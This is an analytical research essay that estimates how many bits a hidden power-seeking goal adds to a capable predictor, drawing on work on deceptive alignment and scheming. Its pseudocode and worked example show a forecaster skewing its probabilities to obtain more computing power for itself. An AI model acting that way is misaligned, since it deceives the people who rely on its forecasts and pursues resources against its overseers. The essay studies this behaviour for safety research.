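# The description length of a goal added to a capable world model

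## What is being counted, and against what baseline

A system that predicts well must contain some representation of how its subject works, which researchers call a world model. Training on enough text can give a system a world model that covers people, markets, computers and the system itself. Some researchers argue that adding a goal to such a system takes only a few bits, because a short code can point at a concept the world model already contains. Others argue that a hidden goal needs a much longer description, which must include a rule for departing from honest prediction, a way to recognise when acting is worthwhile, and a way to keep the false answers consistent with all the others.

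Both camps state their case in bits, so one can try to add the bits up. Doing so requires defining the quantity and choosing a baseline, and the camps disagree partly because they use different baselines.

### Forecasts and programs in the same unit

Here, a predictor takes a question and returns a probability. Training scores it with log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits. A 50% forecast has a loss of one bit whatever happens. A 99% forecast has a loss of about 0.0145 bits if the event happens and about 6.6 bits if it does not. Expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, so log loss favours a plain predictor, meaning one that answers every question with its best probability estimate and does nothing else.

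Bits also measure the length of messages, and the two uses are closely linked. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) derives the best code for reporting uncertain events, in which an outcome of probability p gets a codeword of log(1/p) bits. His example is a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the remaining four, 1/64. Identifying the winner by number takes three bits per race. A code with a one-bit name for the favourite and six-bit names for the four outsiders takes two bits on average. Log loss is therefore the number of bits it would take to send the true answers to someone who already has the forecasts.

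Programs have lengths in bits too, and here the dispute proper begins. The description length of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard formula:

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. We assume that no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where each one ends. Two programs can then be joined without a separator, which makes it convenient to measure the parts of a system separately and add up their lengths.

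No procedure computes K in general, but upper bounds are easier to prove than lower bounds. Anyone can show that an object's description length is at most 300 bits by writing a 300-bit program for it, but it is usually infeasible to prove that no shorter program exists. People who think goals have short descriptions therefore have the easier job, since they need only one short program. Their opponents have to rely on a counting argument. There are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so most members of a large enough collection of objects have no short description. This argument is sound for typical members, but a goal that training finds because it is simple would not be typical.

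### Length given a world model

Nobody in the dispute thinks a goal is cheap to describe from nothing. To define "computing power" to a machine that has no other information, one would have to define computers, and so electricity, and so a fair amount of physics and commerce. The claim concerns the conditional description length, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* defines in the same way except that the program receives some side information y free of charge:

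K(x | y) = min{ |p| : U(p, y) = x }

K(G | W) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal G to a machine that already has the world model W.

A cookbook shows how much shorter a description can be when the recipient already has most of the information. Suppose the book holds 1,024 recipes, each of which would take 2,000 bits to write out. Sending a recipe to someone who owns the book takes only ten bits, enough to give its number, because 2^10 = 1,024. The recipe is as complex as before, but the owner already has its full text, along with the other 1,023. A recipe that isn't in the book still takes the full 2,000 bits, or perhaps a few hundred if it is a variation on one that is.

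The general form of this bookkeeping is the chain rule:

K(W, G) = K(W) + K(G | W), up to small terms

Describing both the book and the choice of a recipe takes about two million bits for the book plus ten for the choice. The same addition rule holds exactly for average uncertainty in Shannon's information theory.

For description lengths, the "small terms" can matter. According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, the rule holds up to a constant only if the side information is the shortest program for W. If the side information is W itself, the error can grow with the logarithm of the quantities involved, and no better proof can remove it. For a world model of a trillion bits, that logarithm is about 40. An error of 40 bits is negligible relative to the length of the world model, but it is about as large as some estimates of the number of bits the goal adds.

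Estimating a goal's marginal description length directly avoids subtracting one enormous total from another. Suppose a deviating predictor has the same world model as the plain predictor and answers honestly except on selected questions, where its answers serve a goal. Its marginal description length is the number of extra bits needed to specify it to someone who already has the plain predictor. This is a conditional description length, so the chain rule's error enters only when calculating totals.

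### The choice of language

The shortest program in one language need not be the shortest in another. The definition still works because, by the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that the two description lengths of any object differ by at most c. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) give a short proof in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*. One machine can run the other's programs with an interpreter in front of them. The interpreter has the same length for every program, and that length is the constant. The theorem also covers conditional description lengths.

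Andrei Kolmogorov addressed the size of the constant in 1965, in a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote. He supposed that reasonable choices of machine would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", and concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was, for practical purposes, a definite number. A difference of hundreds of bits is small relative to the complexity of a long novel, but it matters much more for a goal that one side estimates at 50 bits and the other at several hundred or several thousand. *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) includes the same warning in general form, that the choice of machine matters and the measure becomes universal only after one has fixed a reference machine.

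The theorem allows even a contrived universal language in which "acquire computing power" is a one-symbol command, so the goal would add almost nothing to the description length. Another language might make honest reporting the default and require a long description for every exception. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He notes that people often dismiss the constant, and doubts that doing so is justified in this argument.

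A rich world model probably reduces the dependence on the choice of language without removing it. If W includes the common programming languages, a program that has W as side information can call an interpreter by name instead of containing one, so the penalty for starting in the "wrong" language falls to the length of that name plus some connecting code. Even so, a difference of a few dozen bits between two estimates is weak evidence of anything, while a difference of tens of thousands of bits should persist under any reasonable change of language.

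### Other things that people call simplicity

People who argue about which system training will produce often appeal to "simplicity" without specifying what has to be simple. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger (evhub) argued that training may well favour systems that behave well only to preserve some other goal. Carlsmith reads the simplicity in Hubinger's argument as the length of the code one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and calls this re-writing simplicity. It is close to description length and likewise depends on the choice of language.

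Carlsmith prefers what he calls parameter simplicity, which is how many of the network's parameters (the numbers that training sets) the algorithm uses. This measure doesn't require imagining the algorithm rewritten as code. It also gives a reason why training would favor simpler algorithms, since parameters are limited and an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other work that lowers the loss. But the two measures can give different results. "Use the concept stored at address 12,634" is a short line of code. In a network, where a concept may be a pattern spread over thousands of numbers, connecting it to the output might mean adjusting thousands of parameters or slightly strengthening an existing connection.

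People also call a behaviour simple when a large fraction of all possible parameter settings produce it. That fraction is already a probability, and Carlsmith warns against equating simplicity with prior probability, because the claim that simpler things are likelier then becomes true by definition and stops being evidence. He also doesn't assume that all these measures track one objective simplicity, though he grants that different measures often agree. From here on, "description length" always means the length of a program.

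### A baseline without a goal

The sum in evhub's post consists of the complexities of the world model, the optimisation procedure, and the goal. Every candidate system in the comparison has the same world model and optimisation procedure, so their totals can differ only in the complexity of the goal. Robert Kirk objected in a comment under the post that even this difference may disappear, since each candidate's goal can be a reference to something in the shared world model.

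The baseline in that exchange is a system that already pursues a goal, and replacing that goal with another may well add little description length. A plain predictor, by contrast, has no optimisation procedure that chooses its answers for their effects. It may represent planning in great detail, since it has to predict chess players and finance ministers, but it doesn't use that planning to choose what it reports. A description of a deviating predictor must therefore specify the connection between planning and answers as well as the goal. Carlsmith raises a version of this worry even for systems that do pursue goals, suggesting that reasoning about when to defect may need additional parameters, which a comparison of goals alone leaves out.

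The most developed proposal for building a plain predictor is the Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to train a network toward the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on the data by Bayes' rule, and they suggest a prior that favours causal models with shorter descriptions. The training data separates facts from claims. In an example from Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, the network should train on the true statement that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, not on the false statement that it does. The training objective reaches its minimum only when every answer equals the posterior, and no part of training may reward an answer for what happens after someone relies on it.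 "Honest" here means calibrated and free of strategy. The posterior can still be wrong where the data is thin, but such an error does not count as a deviation. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and that predictors with such a pattern are rare among those with similar loss. Their predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. This affects the count because a network that has learned to imitate people may already contain some of the goal-directed machinery that a deviation would otherwise have to add. The design is still more a list of requirements than a system, since the paper specifies what the labelling of the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

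### The running example and its prices

Suppose a forecasting system of this kind answers a billion yes-or-no questions. Most are about topics such as crop yields, court rulings and drug trials. A few bear on the system's own future, such as whether a planned data centre will open on time, whether a cheaper rival would forecast as well, or whether an audit of its hardware would find waste. The system might have the goal "more computing power for this system". A version that acted on this goal would give the same answers as a version without it on nearly every question, but on a few it would shift the probability in whichever direction made it more likely to get more hardware.

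The marginal description length is the length of the shortest patch that turns the plain version into the deviating one. A crude patch would list the questions to falsify. Picking one question out of a billion takes 30 bits, so a list of a thousand, written out one after another, would run to 30,000 bits before it specified a single false answer. A rule can be far shorter than a list. To work as a rule, the patch has to do four things, and each needs a price:

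- name the goal, by picking out "computing power" and "this system" among everything the world model represents;
- act on it, by searching for the answer that serves the goal best and reporting that answer in place of the honest estimate;
- recognise when a question is worth a false answer;
- stay consistent, so that a false answer today does not clash with related answers tomorrow.

For illustration, this report assumes that it takes 50 bits to name a concept in the world model and 20 bits to call a routine the system already has. Nobody has measured either length in a trained network. Fifty bits are enough to distinguish about 10^15 concepts, a number Carlsmith uses as an intuition pump, and 20 bits are enough to distinguish about a million routines. An efficient code would give common concepts shorter names, so 50 bits may well be too many for something as ordinary as computing power.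 Both lengths also assume a description language in which the world model serves as a numbered library whose entries any program can call.

Moderate errors in these estimates make little difference. If a name takes 30 bits rather than 50, a patch with three names shrinks by 60 bits, which is well within the variation Kolmogorov allowed for the choice of machine. But the estimates don't apply to a concept or routine that the library lacks. The patch would have to spell that part out in full, which could change the total by orders of magnitude, since a working piece of software can take many thousands of bits to specify.

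## The cost of naming a goal

The argument that goals add little description length starts from systems that behave identically. In his 2022 talk, evhub imagined developers who train a system on a demanding task until it makes no mistakes, even on examples designed to expose a misunderstanding. Quite different systems could reach that standard, and the developers couldn't tell from behaviour in training which one they had. He illustrated these systems with three people who follow the Bible to the letter, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris.

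Jesus Christ follows the Bible because he has the same values as God. The corresponding system has the developers' objective written out in full in its weights. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out what that is. In the corresponding system, the weights hold only a pointer to the objective, and the system looks up the content in its world model. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows the Bible because he is afraid of hell. The corresponding system pursues an unrelated long-term goal, and behaves well in training because that will serve the goal later.

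All three systems need a good world model and a procedure for finding effective actions to do the task, so evhub compares only the length of the shortest objective each could have. The Christ-like system must encode the developers' whole objective. The Luther-like system needs the shortest reference that picks out the right thing in every training situation. The Pascal-like system can have any long-term goal, so it needs only the shortest one, perhaps gold coins or paperclips. A more complicated training objective therefore adds to the description length of the Christ-like and Luther-like systems but not to that of the Pascal-like system.

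This comparison assumes that training ends up at the simplest system that fits the data, whatever route it takes. For the case where the route matters, evhub makes a separate argument about how quickly each change to a system improves its performance.

The Pascal-like system has to represent what the developers want as well as its own goal, but evhub argues that this doesn't make it longer, because the developers' wishes needn't be stored in its weights as a goal. The system derives them from its world model each time it runs, and the result exists only in its activations, the temporary values that a network computes for each input. This takes extra computation, which he counts as a disadvantage, but adds no length. His argument assumes that such reasoning already controls what the system does, which is not the case in a plain predictor.

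The Luther-like system's pointer takes a longer description than it seems to need. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short pointer to its mother, but it will follow a person instead if a person hatched the egg. Developers who want a system to follow instructions face the same difficulty, because "whatever this human says", "whatever the person in that chair says" and "whatever Bob, the head of the company, says" agree most of the time. Each wrong version lowers performance in some situations, so training has to keep refining the pointer until it is right in all of them.

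evhub gave no figure for the resulting difference. Ten bits, he said, might be few enough to overcome with modest changes to training, whereas 10,000 might mean redesigning it, and he didn't know where the true number lay. He also called the three-part split a simplification and expected real systems to be messier.

### A million parameters or fifty bits

Carlsmith tried to put numbers on the difference. He first estimated how many parameters a network could use to represent a concept such as honesty. If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them, ten billion, to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up at most a million parameters on average. Carlsmith thinks this estimate is quite conservative, and mentions that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. Dividing by that number instead would give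 20,000 parameters per concept.

Replacing a goal that contains honesty with one that takes a single parameter would therefore save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network. The calculation treats each parameter as belonging to a single concept, which is surely wrong in detail. Still, it gives a rough idea of how many parameters a goal would need if it had to include its own copy of the concept.

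However, no system in the comparison needs a copy. A system that games its training already has to represent honesty, reward and the developers' intentions, so the relevant quantity is the number of extra parameters needed to make an existing concept guide behaviour. Carlsmith's second estimate addresses this. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 concepts that could each serve as a goal. There are exactly 2^50 strings of 50 zeros and ones, so each concept can have its own string. 50 bits are therefore always enough to name a concept, and an efficient code needs no more than that on average. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical concept instead of the simplest one takes at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

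The figure of 2^50 concepts is generous. It allows about a thousand concepts per parameter, which is possible only if most of them are combinations that the network can assemble as needed. Nineteen bits are enough to pick out any word in a vocabulary of 500,000. But Carlsmith notes that the exact number of concepts hardly matters, because multiplying it by a thousand adds only about ten bits to each name.

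The names needn't all be the same length either. A code could begin every name with an extra digit, 0 for the 1,024 most common concepts and 1 for all the others. The common concepts would then have 11-bit names, and the other names would grow only from 50 bits to 51. If computing power is one of the common concepts, its name would be 39 bits shorter. The number of short names is limited, though. A code that used all 1,024 ten-bit strings as names would have no strings left for other concepts, because every longer string begins with one of them.

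Carlsmith pictures the library as a database in which concepts that are simpler to represent come first, an image he got from Daniel Kokotajlo. His locations are invented, but we can calculate how long each address would be. The table uses the Elias delta code, a standard way of writing whole numbers so that a reader can tell where each one ends.

| Entry in Carlsmith's imaginary database | Location | Address in bits |
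|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 15 | 8 |
| A hidden goal in the first hundred entries | up to 100 | at most 11 |
| The goal the developers intended | 12,634 | 20 |
| Reward | 35,364 | 24 |
| Wabi-sabi | 125,355 | 25 |

Wabi-sabi is the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. In the illustration, representing it takes 10,000 parameters and representing pleasure takes 23, but their addresses differ by only 17 bits. A hidden goal in the first hundred entries would take at least 9 fewer bits than the intended goal.

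Carlsmith puts little weight on this picture. He sees no clear reason why concepts that take few parameters to represent should also take few to point at, and suspects that a system with the concepts of pleasure and wabi-sabi could pursue either with about equally few extra parameters. He also argues that if training selects hard for the shortest pointer, and "maximise hydrogen" happens to have it, then a system trained to collect gold coins should end up maximising hydrogen, which he doubts would happen. One could reply that concepts which matter in training get shorter pointers, but that would shorten the pointer to the intended goal too.

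Although 50 bits is only a twenty-billionth of the network's size, it could greatly reduce the chance that training finds such a system, since under some assumptions each bit halves that chance.

### The price of predicting

A hidden goal saves length only if it replaces something longer. evhub's argument was about complicated objectives, and in the same talk he guessed that systems trained only to predict would not be deceptive, because their objective is simple. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this exception, measuring a goal's length given a good world model. "Satisfy human preferences" is still long by this measure, since even a perfect model of the world leaves open which facts about people count as their preferences. By contrast, nearly all the difficulty of predicting the next word lies in modelling the world, and the rest, minimising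 the log loss, should be "almost trivial to encode". The paper concludes that the prediction goal is about as short as the shortest long-term goals, so a hidden goal may save no length.

The chain rule connects this comparison to the marginal description length. Let P be the plain predictor and D the deviating one. Describing both takes K(P) + K(D | P) bits in one order and K(D) + K(P | D) bits in the other, so, up to small terms,

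K(D) − K(P) = K(D | P) − K(P | D)

The left-hand side is the difference in total length, which is what evhub compares. K(D | P) is the marginal description length, or the length of the patch. K(P | D) is the number of bits needed to recover the plain predictor from the deviating one, which is the amount the hidden goal saves.

The saving depends on how the deviating predictor works. If it is a plain predictor with a patch, a very short program can remove the patch, so the saving is close to zero. A Pascal-like system has no rule for honest reporting and answers honestly only when its goal calls for it, so recovering the plain predictor requires supplying that rule. At the illustrative figure of 20 bits for calling a routine, "report the probability that the world model gives" takes very few bits to specify, so the saving is still small. The rule also has to specify what the probability refers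 to, which is harder.

Carlsmith is confused about why prediction error should be much simpler than reward, and his confusion seems justified. When a system is trained on a reward signal, its world model should come to represent whatever earns reward. Something close to reward should then have a short description in terms of that model, just as prediction error does in a predictor. evhub had argued that reward is harder to specify than it looks, because it could mean the value of a mathematical function or the contents of some transistors, but prediction error is ambiguous in the same way. Both probably have short descriptions. The argument about predictors would still hold, since it only requires that prediction have a short description, but predictors would have no special advantage here over systems trained on a simple reward.

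### Which data the prediction is about

Hubinger and colleagues point out a complication in their own argument. To predict data, a system needs both a model of the world and a rule for how the world gives rise to the data. The rule describes a source of data, which they call a "camera" though it needn't be a physical one, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". For the training data, the camera is just another fact about the world. In new situations, though, several data streams might fit the description, or no people might be left to collect data. Many rules that agree on the training data disagree in these situations, so the description of the predictor has to include enough bits to pick one.

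The shortest solution may be to leave the camera unspecified. The system would then weigh every process that could be generating its data by how well it fits that data. But one such process is a simulation, and a system that gave this possibility enough weight would predict whatever the people running the simulation chose to show it. To rule this out, the description must restrict the system to physical cameras, which takes more bits.

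This could again favour hidden goals. A system that seeks power doesn't need a rule about cameras in its weights, because it can work out while running which answer will serve it best. Hubinger and colleagues worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" may be the most compact way to encode a camera that looks acceptable. But the hidden goal also needs a camera. A system that maximises paperclips must be able to count them in any possible state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to depend mainly on which camera is shorter, and treat differences in how systems use their cameras to produce answers as minor. That assumption is doubtful when the baseline is a plain predictor.

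They also suggest collecting data as simply as possible, to shorten the honest camera. Taken literally, this implies that a dataset with a one-line definition, such as every page linked from a forum post with more than three votes, would make hidden goals noticeably less likely than the mixtures laboratories use. This is hard to believe, because a network probably has no single rule for its data source that it looks up before answering. The details of the source will have influenced many of its parameters, and a few more bits in the definition shouldn't matter much.

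For the forecasting system, the camera is whatever counts as the right answer. It could be "the event happens" or "the answer file records that the event happened", which differ whenever the file is wrong. If the world model has both concepts, choosing one takes a 50-bit name, so the whole rule for honest reporting takes about 70 bits, and a Pascal-like system would save at most that many. If the world model has neither concept and the camera needs a definition of several thousand bits, the system could save more bits than are needed to name the hidden goal. That seems unlikely for a system that can already tell an event from a report of it.

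### Whether the concept is there to name

Every description length so far has assumed that the world model contains the concept in a form that a short code can pick out. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argued that this assumption often fails for human values. People value things that they infer rather than observe, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. Statisticians call such quantities latent variables, and a person's latent variables may not correspond to anything in an AI's world model, or in the world. Someone might want ghosts to actually be happy, for example, rather than just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI trying to help that person should aim for.

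Wentworth's other example shows how a pointer can pick out the wrong thing. An AI shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low when they see news photographs of mass graves, but don't notice the killings in worlds where no photographs appear. The AI concludes that people prefer atrocities to go unreported. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) makes a related point formally. It analyses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's values from their behaviour, and shows that ignoring the person's concepts can lead the machine to misread those values systematically.

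The pointers problem arises when someone has a concept and needs to convey it to a machine. A hidden goal doesn't have to match any human concept, and if it arises by pointing, it points at something the network already represents. The pointers problem therefore adds much more to the description length of the goals developers want than to that of the goals they fear.

It also adds little to the description length of "computing power". Wentworth grants that some latent variables correspond to real patterns. Even an alien with a radically different world model could recognise trees, because examining one tree gives information about others. Computing power is a pattern of this kind. It helps to predict electricity demand, share prices and the abilities of AI systems, and a forecaster could hardly predict all of these without representing it.

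A capable world model could still lack the concept of "computing power". The most compressed model might consist of something like the laws of physics and a very long computation. Computing power would then appear only in the results of running the program, and the goal would have to include a procedure for finding it there. Real networks have limited time for each answer, so they are more likely to store ready-made concepts.

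Even when the concept exists, someone has to specify what its pointer refers to. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain how this goes wrong for a system that maximises the signal from a reward button. The system can get more signal by seizing the button than by pleasing the people who press it, a failure called wireheading. One remedy, from Daniel Dewey, is to have the system judge each plan's predicted outcome by its current standard, under which seizing the button scores badly. But someone still has to specify that standard. If it refers to what people want, the system must first identify people, and it may then find that changing their wants is easier than satisfying them, for instance by giving them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug. Demski and Garrabrant call the missing solution a stable pointer to value.

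"Computing power for this system" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean chips in a building, an entry in the operator's inventory, or the system's own estimate of either. "This system" could mean the present weights, every copy now running, or all later versions. A developer who needed one particular reading would have to rule out the others, as in the duckling example. A hidden goal doesn't have to meet this requirement, because none of the readings is the correct one. If the readings are already separate concepts in the world model, specifying one takes few bits, such as four bits to pick one out of sixteen.

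### Whether a network has a slot for goals

A name for a goal is useful only if the system has a place to put it. Carlsmith describes a common picture in which a goal-achieving engine has a separate "goal slot", and changing the slot's contents redirects the whole engine. He doubts that real networks are divided so cleanly. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and argue that we shouldn't expect training to produce a slot at all. An engine that can serve any goal has to keep a lot of information that its present goal never uses, and it gives up the shortcuts that specialisation allows. They quote Beren Millidge, who says such flexibility takes a lot of resources and sees no reason to treat it as the default. They add that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules.

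This criticism rests on a view that Belrose and Pope call goal reductionism. On this view, a network learns many habits, each triggered by some context, and a goal is only a summary of those habits that people may or may not find convenient. If so, there is no 50-bit entry to change. Changing the goal means changing the habits, which takes as many bits as it takes to describe all those changes together.

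Belrose and Pope also doubt that an explicit objective inside a network would govern its behaviour. In their example, hospital software prompts a language model for many operation plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice suits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They argue that as the number of plans grows, the software finds plans that fool the classifier, rather than blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery. One such plan has the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

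The hospital example is convincing about crude scores but less so about a concept in a rich world model, because such a concept has to give sensible results across a huge range of forecasts. The concept could still fail in extreme cases, and a search for the highest score tends to end up there. But a system that slightly shifts a few probabilities is not searching among extreme cases.

In the comments under the post, one reader agreed that the first transformatively useful AI systems may well lack internal goals of the relevant kind, but thought that if we assume a fixed goal slot, there are fairly good arguments for a serious probability of scheming. The reader added that human brains may have no neat slot either, yet some changes to a brain would make a person coherently pursue different goals, and people certainly scheme. Others have replied that one general search procedure can be shorter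 than a separate solution to every problem, in which case pressure towards short descriptions would favour something like a slot. This seems right in principle, but comparing the lengths would require a more exact definition of search.

Much of the disagreement is about what training will produce, but a short patch with a slot can exist even if training never produces it. Belrose and Pope's criticism therefore has little bearing on the patch's length, but it weakens the inference that a short patch is a likely outcome.

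A forecaster's ability to answer arbitrary questions can also stand in for a slot. The forecaster must already be able to turn a phrase such as "computing power for this system" into an estimate, so a patch can name the goal by passing it that phrase. This lets us check the number of bits needed without relying on numbered concepts. The phrase has 31 characters, counting spaces. At five bits per character, enough for 26 letters and a space, it takes 155 bits. Any system that understands English can be given the goal in that many bits plus the code that passes the phrase along.

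With the illustrative figures, describing the goal takes 120 bits. The names "computing power" and "this system" take 50 bits each, and one call to a routine that estimates how much of something a given party will have takes 20. If each name took 11 bits, the total would fall to 42. Writing the phrase out in English would raise the total from 120 bits to 175. The patch keeps the rule for honest reporting, so there are no saved bits to subtract.

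| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Name the goal | 120 |

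## The cost of turning prediction into action

The ability to estimate how much computing power a system will have next year does not by itself change the system's answers. For a goal to affect those answers, the system also needs a planner, which is a procedure that searches for the output expected to best serve a given goal. The system must then output the planner's choice instead of its honest estimate.

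### Two programs

The plain predictor makes a single call to its world model and reports the result:

```
answer(question):
    honest = estimate(question)
    return honest
```

The deviating predictor has four more lines:

```
answer(question):
    honest = estimate(question)
    if worth_acting(question):
        for each a in candidates(honest):
            score[a] = GOAL given suppose(release(question, a))
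        return best(score)
    return honest
```

GOAL stands for the 120-bit expression from the previous section, which already includes the call that estimates computing power. The new lines work as follows.

- The condition takes two calls, one for the branch and one for the recogniser, which is the part that decides which questions are worth a false answer. Only the call to the recogniser counts here, because its contents are a separate item.
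- The search takes two calls, one to list possible answers and one to go through them. For a yes-or-no question, the list could be the 99 whole percentages from 1% to 99%.
- The estimate of each answer's effect takes two calls. `release` describes the event that the system publishes the answer a, and `suppose` makes the world model work out what would follow.
- The choice takes two calls, one to find the highest score and one to report that answer instead of the honest one.

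Eight calls at 20 bits each come to 160 bits. The program's references to its four variables add fewer than 20 bits, which the estimate excludes.

Suppose the system's best estimate is a 60% chance that a planned data centre will open on time. If the system publishes 60%, the operator will order 10,000 chips. If it publishes 65%, the operator will order 10,400. If it publishes 80%, an auditor will object and the order will fall to 9,000. If no other answer leads to a larger order, the program returns 65%.

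The search is simple because the only available action is to publish a number. A chess program has to search long sequences of moves, but this program only tries 99 options, and the difficult computation happens in the world model. Planning ten answers jointly would mean comparing about 10^20 combinations, which would require more computation but not a longer program.

### When a routine is missing

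The figure of 160 bits is for a system that already has every routine the patch calls. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions. As before, it counts 20 bits for each instruction of new code and five bits for each character of English text.

| What the predictor already has | Bits for the action part |
|---|---|
| A complete planner that accepts any goal and any set of actions | 100 |
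| All eight routines separately | 160 |
| No routine for suppositions, but it understands the words "supposing this system answers" | 285 |
| No search routines, so the patch needs ten instructions of its own | 300 |
| No way to work out the effects of its answers, so the patch needs a thousand instructions | about 20,000 |

A missing search routine adds little to the length of the patch, since going through a list and keeping the best item takes a short program in any language. A missing estimate of effects adds far more. The figure of a thousand instructions is a guess, and probably a low one for a model of how investors, operators and auditors respond to forecasts. The length of the patch therefore depends mostly on whether a good predictor can already predict the effects of its own answers.

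### Borrowing a planner from the model of people

Hubinger and colleagues describe almost the same two programs in words. Their predictive model outputs the most likely next observation, while their deceptive agent selects the output that leads to the best result for its objective. They treat the difference in length as minor because both procedures are simple. That is reasonable if the system has a planner to call, and they argue that it will.

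People plan years ahead, so a system that predicts them well arguably needs machinery capable of long-term optimisation, even if it uses that machinery only for prediction. For the same reason, it is doubtful that a very capable predictor could be just a loose collection of heuristics. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, might then repurpose this machinery relatively easily, especially if reinforcement learning follows. But training on text prediction doesn't directly reward a system for having long-term goals, so acquiring them would be an additional step.

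Another candidate is an agent that maximises its predictive accuracy over the long run. Its goal is close to the training objective, so specifying it takes very few bits. But such an agent might give a poor forecast today if that would make tomorrow's questions easier, for example by calming a volatile market. To act on even this short goal, it needs the same search and the same estimates of its actions' effects as an agent that wants computing power.

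Borrowing a planner from the world model may not work, because the model might predict what other agents will do without containing a planner that a new program can call. A forecaster might predict a finance minister from what ministers did in similar years, without simulating any planning. Even if it does simulate the minister's planning, the routine may have ministers' aims and options built in. The patch can use the routine only if it can replace the minister's goal with a new one and the minister's options with the system's own possible answers.

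This objection probably weakens as the predictor becomes more general. Shortcuts are enough to predict familiar people in familiar situations. But to predict what an invented organisation with a strange aim would do with strange powers, a system has to work out the choice from the aim and the available options. Such a system already takes the goal and the actions as inputs.

Such a system could also take its instructions in English. The phrase "the answer most likely to bring computing power for this system" has 63 characters, or 315 bits. The patch would have the system estimate the probability that the phrase describes each candidate, then report the candidate with the highest probability. The goal and the action together take 455 bits, including seven calls for the condition, the search and the choice. They take 280 bits when the patch calls the routines directly. The program is still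 short, but it relies on the system answering a difficult question well.

Carlsmith's doubt about a separate goal slot is a deeper worry because it also applies to the planner. If goal-directedness is "messy", as he puts it, and emerges from a jumble of heuristics, local values and sub-goals, the network may have no separate planner to reuse.

Carlsmith illustrates one consequence with two people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the payment at the end so that he can make paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first, who has many tastes and habits suited to bricks, but he puts little weight on the argument. It applies mainly to a system that has replaced its whole interest in forecasting with something else. A patched predictor keeps all its forecasting habits and uses them on nearly every question. Messiness would still be a problem for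 the planner. If the network has separate sets of habits for predicting companies and governments, neither may work for an agent that can act only by publishing a probability. The patch would then have to build the missing parts, and nobody knows how many bits that takes.

### Acting and predicting in the same network

An early experiment suggested that prediction and action might not combine well. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo language models with assistants made from them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The assistants were worse at predicting text in all nine collections tested, even those of chat data. Further training on the target texts did not close the gap.

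But the assistants were very good at predicting their own writing. On text they had generated themselves, they gave their top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of an assistant's responses to a prompt. These repeated passages seemed to serve as an outline for the rest of the text.

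They suggest that the trade-off may be fundamental. An agent has to make its own future behaviour predictable to carry out a long plan, but a predictor has to preserve uncertainty about what comes next. General systems might therefore combine an agent with a separate world model. Bengio and colleagues later took a similar approach with the Scientist AI, putting any agency the system needs into code outside the predictor. They cite the experiment when they distinguish predicting agents from being one.

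The models in the experiment are now old, and the result is weak evidence about the length of a patch. Feedback training changed nearly everything the assistants wrote, while a deviating predictor changes a few numbers and doesn't need an outline for a long text. The result is more relevant to the assumption that a short program could recover the plain predictor from the deviating one. Retraining did not easily restore the assistants' predictive ability, so feedback training probably didn't just add a neat, removable patch, although the difficulty of retraining a network is not a measure of program length.

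### Predicting the effects of one's own answers

In the Scientist AI, the most expensive routine in the table is a design requirement. A published forecast can change the event it is about. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers call this performative prediction. To handle it, Bengio and colleagues ask that a released forecast q satisfy

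q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q is the trained predictor, y is the event, x is the background information, and Q̃ is the answer the system releases. In words, the predictor's estimate must still be q after the predictor accounts for the effect of releasing q.

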